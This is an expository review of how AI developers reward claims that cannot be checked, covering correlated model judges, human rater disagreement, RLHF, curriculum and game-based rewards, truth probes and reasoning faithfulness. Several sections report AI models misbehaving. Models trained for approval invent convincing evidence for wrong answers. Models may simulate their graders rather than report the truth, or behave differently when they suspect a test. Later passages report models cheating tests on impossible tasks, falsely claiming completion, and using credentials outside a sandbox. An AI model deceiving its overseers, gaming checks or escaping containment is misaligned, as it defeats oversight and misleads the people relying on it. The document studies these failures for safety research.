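Developers can use several judges from different companies, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and the majority answer counted as correct.

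If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. On the main set of questions φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of questions. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

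Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges when it compared pairs of answers on RewardBench, a benchmark for model judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Neither result comes from grading rubric criteria. If the Scale AI panel's errors were as correlated as those in Kohli's main test, its three members would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

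Judges from different families can also disagree almost completely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared science answers from before and after rubric training, without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A developer would conclude from the first judge that training had improved nearly every answer, and from the second that it had made most of them worse.

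## Evaluative claims, which have no agreed answer to check

Two model judges may disagree about which answer is better. If the dispute is about a fact, one judge may be wrong, even if nobody can find out which. But a dispute about quality or importance may have no right answer until somebody chooses a standard.

### One sentence taken apart

Consider the sentence "Strassen's 1969 paper is the most important study of matrix multiplication." Part of it is factual. Strassen showed that large n × n matrices can be multiplied in fewer than n³ operations, and later researchers built on that result. A checker can confirm this, count citations and look for rival studies. "Matrix Multiplication via Arithmetic Progressions," published in 1990, is one rival. It lowered the upper bound on the exponent to about 2.376, from Strassen's 2.807.

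The sentence also applies a standard. A study might be important because it influenced later work or because it settled the question. Suppose a reader scores both papers out of 10, giving Strassen 9 for influence and 3 for settling the question, and OpenAI 2 and 10. If influence has weight *w* and settling the question has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

$$\text{Strassen: } 9w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 6w, \qquad \text{OpenAI: } 2w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 8w$$

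Strassen's paper wins when *w* is above 0.5. Two readers who agree on every fact and score could still reach opposite conclusions because they weight the scores differently.

A checker can test the facts and redo the arithmetic, but no source it retrieves will contain the correct *w*. The scores also require judgment, since a citation count doesn't determine whether a paper's influence deserves a 9 or a 7.

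A developer who trains on evaluative claims has to supply a standard for judging them. If a rubric ranks studies by influence, a pass means that the claim agrees with that ranking. If the reward comes from a model trained to predict human ratings, a high score means that people like those raters would probably approve of the claim.

### What more context can settle

Majumdar gives a mathematical version of this split. The reliability ceiling R\* is the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt removes. The rest has two parts:

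$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

Adding information to the prompt could in principle remove the resolvable gap, δ_r, but not the subjective gap, δ_u, so the ceiling cannot exceed 1 − δ_u.

Suppose half the people who ask which paper is more important are historians and half are algorithm designers. If 89% of the historians favor Strassen's paper and 89% of the designers favor OpenAI's, a model that is given only the question has one bit of uncertainty about which answer the person prefers. Learning the person's field reduces that to about half a bit. In this example R\* is 0 and δ_r is 0.5, and δ_u is also 0.5 if nothing else about the person would help.

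That last condition is hard to establish. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable, because the user could state them, and limits the subjective gap to judgments with no fixed value. A follow-up question might show that the remaining historians care about practical speed, and part of the gap would then count as resolvable rather than subjective.

The ceiling also measures how predictable the desired answer is, not whether it is true. If everybody had the same mistaken opinion of each paper, R\* would be 1.

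Majumdar's comparison of public benchmarks fits the theory. On mathematics benchmarks where the top models' scores had bunched together, the best scores were nearly perfect, while on most writing benchmarks the scores had bunched together well below the maximum. Strict or inconsistent grading could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence of a subjective gap.

### Differing standards and labeling noise

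Developers often average several people's ratings to get a more reliable one. Whether this works depends on why the ratings differ. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ is the item's true value, β is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's stable tendency and σ is a temporary error, for instance from tiredness. Averaging many ratings removes the temporary errors, and also the stable tendencies if they cancel out across raters, but it doesn't remove an error that the item causes in every rater.

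This version of the formula assumes that each item has one true value. Chew and colleagues also allow the true value to differ from rater to rater, which suits tasks where several interpretations are valid. The average then depends on the mix of raters. If half the raters give Strassen's paper a 9 and half give it a 3, the average is 6, a score that nobody gave. If the developer instead hires four raters who give it a 9 for every one who gives it a 3, the average rises to 7.8, although no one has changed their mind. If the paper had a single true score of 6 and the ratings differed only through random error, the average would approach 6 whichever raters the developer hired.

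Asking the same people more than once helps tell these cases apart. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) measured how each participant's judgments of emotional scenarios departed from the consensus. The departures on one half of a person's scenarios correlated at 0.66 with those on the other half, but the correlation fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. Much of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people.

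Raters can disagree consistently because one of them is consistently wrong. Chew and colleagues give the example of two raters who judge whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One has medical expertise and always answers correctly, while the other is always wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests a further test, which classifies disagreement as noise if correcting mistakes or clarifying the instructions would generally resolve it, and as signal if the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Medical evidence should settle the vitamin D dispute, but it can't settle how much weight two readers should give to influence.

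### How often people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

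The researchers then looked for causes in samples of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, but most of the disagreements seem to have come from taste or from prompts with several reasonable readings.

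Model judges hid these divisions. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a widely used judging prompt led to a winner instead of a tie:

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner at least as often when people disagreed strongly as when they agreed. Training on these verdicts would teach a model to satisfy one side, with nothing in the verdicts to show that another side existed.

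These raters compared whole answers from a chatbot. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, judge the quality of research, which is closer to the sentence about Strassen. For the 2014 conference, two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of them. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about a quarter if they had chosen at random.

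Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference, split each score into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers, a part for how generous the reviewer was in general, and a part particular to that reviewer's opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. This half could include differences in standards, differences in expertise and noise, which the model can't separate.

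Averaging reviewers' scores helped less than expected from these figures. If personal opinions were independent, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, the prediction for two single reviewers. One possible reason for the low correlation is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another when they discuss a paper.

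### What different views ask of a reward

Many people think that a claim about importance can be true, and that evidence can bear on it indirectly. For example, an important study should change what other researchers do, so a reward could depend on later citations or on whether others adopt the method. The NeurIPS papers give this idea mixed support. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores later received more citations. Among accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was only 0.05. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes this to restricted range, meaning that accepted papers' scores differ too little for a correlation to show.

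An indirect check also needs a standard, because somebody has to decide that citations are a sign of importance. Those who think evaluative claims can be true reply that some standards are plainly worse than others. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by the number of references they contain, and so agree perfectly but still choose badly.

Others hold that "most important" is incomplete without a standard, such as "for its influence on later work". Once a standard is added, the historian and the algorithm designer may no longer disagree. On this view, the reward should depend on whether the claim holds by the standard the user or the prompt supplies. Letting the model choose the standard would be risky, because almost any paper is the most important by some standard, and training would favor whichever standard was easiest to satisfy.

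When the user hasn't supplied a standard, the model could ask for one, but existing judges may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that, on underspecified prompts, a model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification. In a separate benchmark, they found six such prompts where a model had asked a clarifying question, and that model lost five of the comparisons.

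A model could also report how opinion divides instead of giving a verdict. Suppose 60% of a defined group of readers favor Strassen's paper. A reward based on the majority vote teaches the model to name Strassen every time, exactly as it would if everyone agreed. If the model instead states the share *q* who favor Strassen, and each training step scores *q* against one randomly chosen reader with the Brier score, the average penalty is

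$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2$$

This is smallest at *q* = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Claiming that everyone favors Strassen gives 0.4. The evaluative question has become a factual one about a group of readers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains model judges to predict the distribution of people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict both an answer's average rating and how much its ratings will vary. Given one pair of answers on which people disagreed strongly and one on which they agreed, an ordinary reward model trained on MultiPref identified the divisive pair 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The new models did so 62% of the time and predicted which answer people preferred just as well. They are still too unreliable to use for telling people whether opinion on a particular question is divided.

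Reporting the spread of opinion also has problems. Somebody has to choose which group to survey, and a report that 30% of people reject a well-established medical finding could make a factual mistake look like a difference in values. Someone who asks for advice may also want help choosing a standard, which a poll doesn't provide.

### When approval replaces truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's ratings and then trains the policy to score well on it. Researchers can measure how far approval has drifted from the truth only if they know the truth, and evaluative claims have no agreed answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues therefore used tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

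In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The reward came from either a general model of chatbot users' preferences or a model trained on judgments of such arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

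| Task and reward | Rise in approval, all outputs | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

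Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard RLHF. Researchers who had planned to build on the work later inspected the code and found faults that weaken that conclusion. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut them off after 482, so the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the passage. Under these conditions, the policy could do little better than guess and argue persuasively for the guess.

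The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a policy that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result.

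The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but thought this was less likely to explain most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in reinforcement learning software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

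The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence about training in which neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to settle the question. The critics accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. In their experiment, supplying the full text largely fixed the problem. But for an evaluative claim, it would help only with the factual parts, because no passage contains the right value of *w*.

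### Training without an answer key

Some researchers accept that they are training on preferences and try to make those preferences harder to exploit. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as whether a story has a clear plot. An answer's reward for a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins, so a story that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7.

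Training adds the criteria gradually. In the fiction experiments, it adds a new one every 100 steps and gives it half of the total weight, while the older ones share the other half equally. The researchers chose this pace after training models on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the reward approached its maximum while the quality of the stories stopped improving. With the curriculum, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. If they had chosen independently with the same overall preference, they would have all agreed only about 38% of the time, so their judgments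 had much in common.

The method also worked on health questions, where it raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Comparing answers in pairs mattered much less for health than for fiction. Replacing the comparisons with absolute scores reduced the HealthBench gain only to 13.4%, but it lowered the win rate on a fiction benchmark from 73.9% to 55.7%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as listing a treatment's side effects, are easier to verify and so easier to score one answer at a time. This explanation is plausible, though the two subjects differ in other ways.

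*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the open-ended question with one that has a known answer. Its method, SpyRL, is a game in which the model being trained plays all five players. Four see a full document, while the fifth, the spy, sees a version with a section missing. Each player writes a summary, then reads the others' summaries and votes on who the spy is. The software assigned the spy role, so it can check every vote exactly.

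Correct votes earn a reward for voting, and writers lose reward when they attract suspicion. If $m_u$ is the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for another writer *j*, and $\bar{m}$ the average for the four writers who aren't the spy, the writing rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_u - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u - \bar{m}) - \lambda(m_j - \bar{m})$$

where β and λ set the strength of each part. Suppose the spy gets three votes and one of the others gets two, with β = λ = 1. The spy earns −2.5, the wrongly suspected writer −0.875 and the remaining three 1.125 each. The software knows that the suspected writer wasn't the spy, but still lowers that writer's reward because two players thought the summary looked suspicious.

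The exact check therefore applies only to the voting. The reward for writing still depends on the opinions of model judges. Training keeps updating these judges by rewarding them for finding the spy. On a mathematics benchmark, the full method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 79.5%, while a version that never updated the judges reached only 72.3%.

In 100 games each of summarizing and story writing, GPT-4o generally rated texts worse when their writers had received more votes. It also rated the trained 8-billion-parameter model above the original in about 75% of summary comparisons and 77% of creative writing comparisons. In a blind test of stories from a smaller model, doctoral students preferred its trained version 80% of the time on one benchmark and 85% on another. SpyRL roughly matched training that used rubrics with GPT-4o as the judge, winning 48% to 49% of creative writing comparisons,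 and saved about $900 in judging costs.

None of these results measures whether the summaries are true, although players with the full document could notice an invented detail. The game helps less with evaluative claims. Suppose the document is a history of matrix multiplication, and the spy's copy lacks the pages on Strassen's influence. A summary that omits this influence may give the spy away. But if all five players call Strassen's paper the most important study, that claim gives the voters no clue and doesn't affect the reward. A player who read every page and reached an unusual verdict might even lose reward for standing out.

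## Whether truthfulness learned on checkable questions carries over

Developers can't check every claim about causes, influence or importance during training, but they may not need to. A model that learns to work out and state the truth about sums, programs and dated events might also do so when asked why a war began. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

Training on checkable questions can make open-ended writing truthful only if both skill and honesty carry over. The model must work out the answer to an unchecked question, or detect that it can't. It must also report its best answer, even if a checker would have scored a different one higher. Training on mathematics could improve a model's reasoning about wars without making it more likely to state an unwelcome conclusion.

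*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the work that developers want done the true task and the easier work they train on the training proxy. In its example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Directly measuring how well skill at the proxy carries over requires grading the true task, and a developer who could grade that reliably could train on it instead.

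### Two habits that earn the same reward

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical model that learns to label programs as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If every label in the training set is right, the model could earn full reward either by learning to say whether a program is correct or by learning to predict what the engineer would say. The two strategies give different answers only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training set contains no such programs.

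Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between models that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the model can learn their pattern, every fully capable model simulates the evaluator. A model judge that credits any discussion of the right topic makes learnable mistakes of this kind.

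The result for a perfect evaluator shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others that earn the same reward. A model that already represents whether a program works might need to learn a lot about the engineer before it could imitate the engineer's mistakes, so training might produce honest answers first. With a crude checker, imitation might be easier to learn. The theorem doesn't establish which case is more common. It also assumes that every question asks for the value of some definite variable, so it doesn't cover claims such as "Strassen's paper is the most important".

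### Testing one step beyond the checker

Researchers can grade some questions that are harder than the ones in training, even though nobody can grade the hardest. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of someone who can evaluate physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. Training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2 gives some evidence about how it would do on level 3.

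This test can distinguish an honest model from one that imitates its graders only if the graders used in training would get some level 2 problems wrong. Suppose they misjudge 20% of yes-or-no questions at that level, and experts who took no part in training know the answers. Scored against the experts' answers, a model that reports the truth would get 100%, and a model that imitates the graders would get 80%. If the experts had graded the training answers, both models would get 100% at level 2, and the test could not distinguish them.

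Researchers could also test models on questions that people have since answered. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, suggests training a model without anything written after 2020, then testing whether it can make good forecasts and rediscover the main results from later years. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests on completed research projects. But these tests favor questions that somebody eventually settled. Success on them is weaker evidence about questions that stay open, such as the causes of a war, which may still be disputed a century later.

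Carlsmith treats such tests as a way to judge the process behind an answer when the answer itself is too hard to judge. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask about its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. Often a weak check of the output is enough if there is good evidence about the process. For example, a code review that might catch innocent mistakes but miss deliberately hidden bugs is acceptable if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Evidence about a model's process can come from its behavior on other tasks or from tools that examine its internal workings. A model that deliberately behaves well in tests could undermine the behavioral evidence.

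Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can test with experiments or proofs than about philosophy and forecasting, where they must rely mostly on thinking. He hopes AI can do much of the testable work and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science needs conceptual work too, for instance to tell whether an experiment measures what researchers think it does. If so, training on experimental results would improve that judgment only by luck.

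### Whether truth-seeking sustains itself

Clymer makes the most direct case for generalization in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). The post responds to the worry that people who train AI on research they can't judge will get their own mistakes back in a more convincing form. Clymer proposes grading how a model improves its beliefs, including how it updates on evidence and whether it identifies important uncertainties, which graders can do without knowing the answer. Clymer also recommends using questions about which graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment, rather than whether guns should be legal.

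Clymer expects truth-seeking to extend to much harder questions if models are not "egregiously misaligned" at the start and can avoid becoming so, which is a large condition. Such models mostly try to do the job, as human researchers do, and don't secretly aim for high scores or power. Clymer thinks it plausible that models will be badly sycophantic by default, telling people what they want to hear.

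Critics replied that training a model to look well-intentioned doesn't show that it is, and that there are many possibilities between earnest work and deliberate scheming. One added that a model might be able to tell original research from work that humans know how to grade, and behave differently on each. Clymer answered that human researchers have mixed motives too, and that human institutions still tend to make progress. Clymer's condition already includes much of the honesty that has to carry over, so the argument mainly shows that honesty would be enough and doesn't explain how to get it.

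Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, notes that science has repeatedly reached truths that nobody knew or could verify beforehand, and asks which of the mechanisms behind this could become training methods. Hubinger compares experiments to rewards for outcomes and peer review to training against a judge, but is skeptical of peer review because whole fields have learned to produce publishable but false results. Two other mechanisms seem more promising to Hubinger. One is markets, which pay people for good ideas before the outcome is known. This suggests rewarding a model for ideas that improve forecasts. The other is good-faith research, in which people work on a problem for years and share what they find. A model could similarly spend a long time on a problem and then learn from its own result.

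Someone asked how this would work in philosophy, which has neither experiments nor markets to settle disputes. Bowkis and colleagues give a related reason for caution, which is that science corrects mistakes well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until later experiments and a new theory changed their minds. The record of science therefore supports relying on late checks more than doing without checks. Good-faith research comes closer to what easy-to-hard generalization requires, but it depends on the researchers already being honest.

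Bowkis and colleagues are the most pessimistic of these writers. They focus on tasks with no clear criteria, where human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train on human approval, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a set of reports contains 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 10 errors and miss 10. If training then removes eight of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the reports look much better because reviewers find only about 3 errors, but reviewers still miss about 9.

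Bowkis and colleagues say that good performance on open-ended writing doesn't refute this argument, because people can judge much writing reliably enough to train models on their judgments. The skill may have come from that training rather than from training on mathematics and code. This is a fair point about style, but people who enjoy a well-written history may still be unable to tell whether its claims are true.

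### Three harder tests

Some researchers try to get truthful answers from a model without any labels for the questions they care about, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. It assumes that the model already distinguishes true from false internally, and looks for that distinction. One well-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score. The model reads each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimizes

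$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. A probe that detects truth can meet both conditions, but so can a probe that detects any other clear yes-or-no property. For example, if a prompt mentions that a professor agrees with some of the claims, a probe that detects the professor's agreement can score just as well.

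*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these methods alongside easy-to-hard generalization. The easy-to-hard probe learned only from labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text, and used the correct labels for the hard tasks only for testing.

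The first challenge was a distracting feature. Models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a professor favored one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

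The second challenge was a lopsided training set. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which had only learned to compare numbers and didn't use those examples. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

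For the third challenge in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores. They measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. Equal confidence on both kinds of claim would give 50%, and every method without labels for the task scored below 60%. One prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A reader would see a confident verdict on a political claim, with no sign that the method had applied a political standard instead of judging truth.

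Combining several probes, or combining labeled easy examples with unlabeled hard ones, helped in some cases but not reliably. None of the methods involved reinforcement learning, and the models answered without reasoning first. The results are therefore evidence about whether a signal for truth extends to new tasks, but only indirect evidence about what RLVR would do. Canavan and colleagues could see the failures because they had the correct labels, but the same failures could go unnoticed on questions nobody can check.

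*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found limits to transfer. Probes trained on simple facts worked on similar facts but much less well on questions that required counting facts or several steps of arithmetic. On at least one of the counting tasks, the model's internal activity did separate true statements from false ones, but the probe trained on simple facts measured the wrong part of that activity.

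*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports a more hopeful result using peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers and needs no correct labels. Training with this reward recovered most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had lost through training on deceptive answers. This shows that agreement among models can help restore truthful answers, but not what happens when all the models share a mistake, which is also easy to predict.

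In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained on, though that benchmark was also a measurable test.

### Right answers with idle reasoning

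When nobody can check an answer, a reader may try to judge the reasoning behind it. This helps only if the reasoning is clear and the answer depends on it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR that rewards only the final answer produces such reasoning.

They measured dependence by cutting the reasoning short. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first *k* of its *T* reasoning tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

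$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is already 90% likely to give its answer before it starts reasoning, and stays there, the score is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second half, the score is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms.

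For the second measure, sufficiency, Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passed if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. The test is lenient because the answer doesn't have to be right and the reasoning can skip steps.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, causal importance fell on 19 and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before writing its reasons. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

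Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, and were 5 points more accurate on average. On the other puzzles, the models that reasoned had an 18-point advantage. The low scores seem to come from puzzles that the model could learn to solve without writing out its reasoning, so the reward did not favor useful reasoning.

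A few worked explanations fixed much of this. On eight puzzles with very low scores, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, with no final answers included, and then applied RLVR:

| Explanations imitated | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
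| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with more explanations. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without expert explanations and had little effect on accuracy. The sufficiency gains remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question, which a model could have used to game the measure.

The experiment used small models and short puzzles, so larger models could behave differently on problems they can't solve without reasoning. But it shows that a model's score on checkable answers can rise without its stated reasons becoming trustworthy. Even reasoning that passes both tests can contain false statements, because neither test checks whether the statements are true.

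### What frontier models show

Reports on recent models show large gains on checkable work alongside weaker judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, along with parts of the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing. In one exercise, teams used the model on two demanding research projects, and 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

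The same system card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic calls the model highly capable at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but poorly calibrated about novelty and about which technical details matter.

One would expect this pattern if skill on checkable tasks carried over only partly. But Anthropic didn't design the exercise to test that, and the passages don't link the poor calibration to any training method. Novelty is also unusually hard to judge because it involves both a negative claim and an evaluative one.

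Claude Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. But the summary also lists honesty and fewer hallucinations among the model's core training objectives. If Anthropic trained for them directly, the improvement is weak evidence about whether truthfulness carries over from mathematics and code.

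Results on impossible tasks are more worrying, because the honest response to such a task is to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for spring 2026 models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples.

Newer models break the rules less often in some tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to contain a model), where most tasks were impossible without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often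 than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it expects someone to check its work, good results on checkable questions will overstate how truthful it is on the rest.

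## Making claims easier to check: arguments, critics and self-reports

Many questions stay unchecked, even if training on checkable questions makes a model more truthful on the rest. Developers can try to check more of them by requiring more than an answer from the model. It can also give an argument that a weaker checker can follow, face an opponent who looks for mistakes, quote its sources, or report its own faults.

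| Method | What the judge or checker receives | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | A worked solution | Correct solutions that convince a weaker model |
| Debate | An answer, with arguments for and against it | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Adversarial critic | The claim a critic thinks most likely to fail | For the writer, a claim that passes; for the critic, one that fails |
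| Citation | A claim and the passage said to support it | Claims that match their sources |
| Confession | A separate report on the answer's faults | An honest report, however bad the answer was |

### Solutions that a weaker model can follow

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can make its working harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. It became accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

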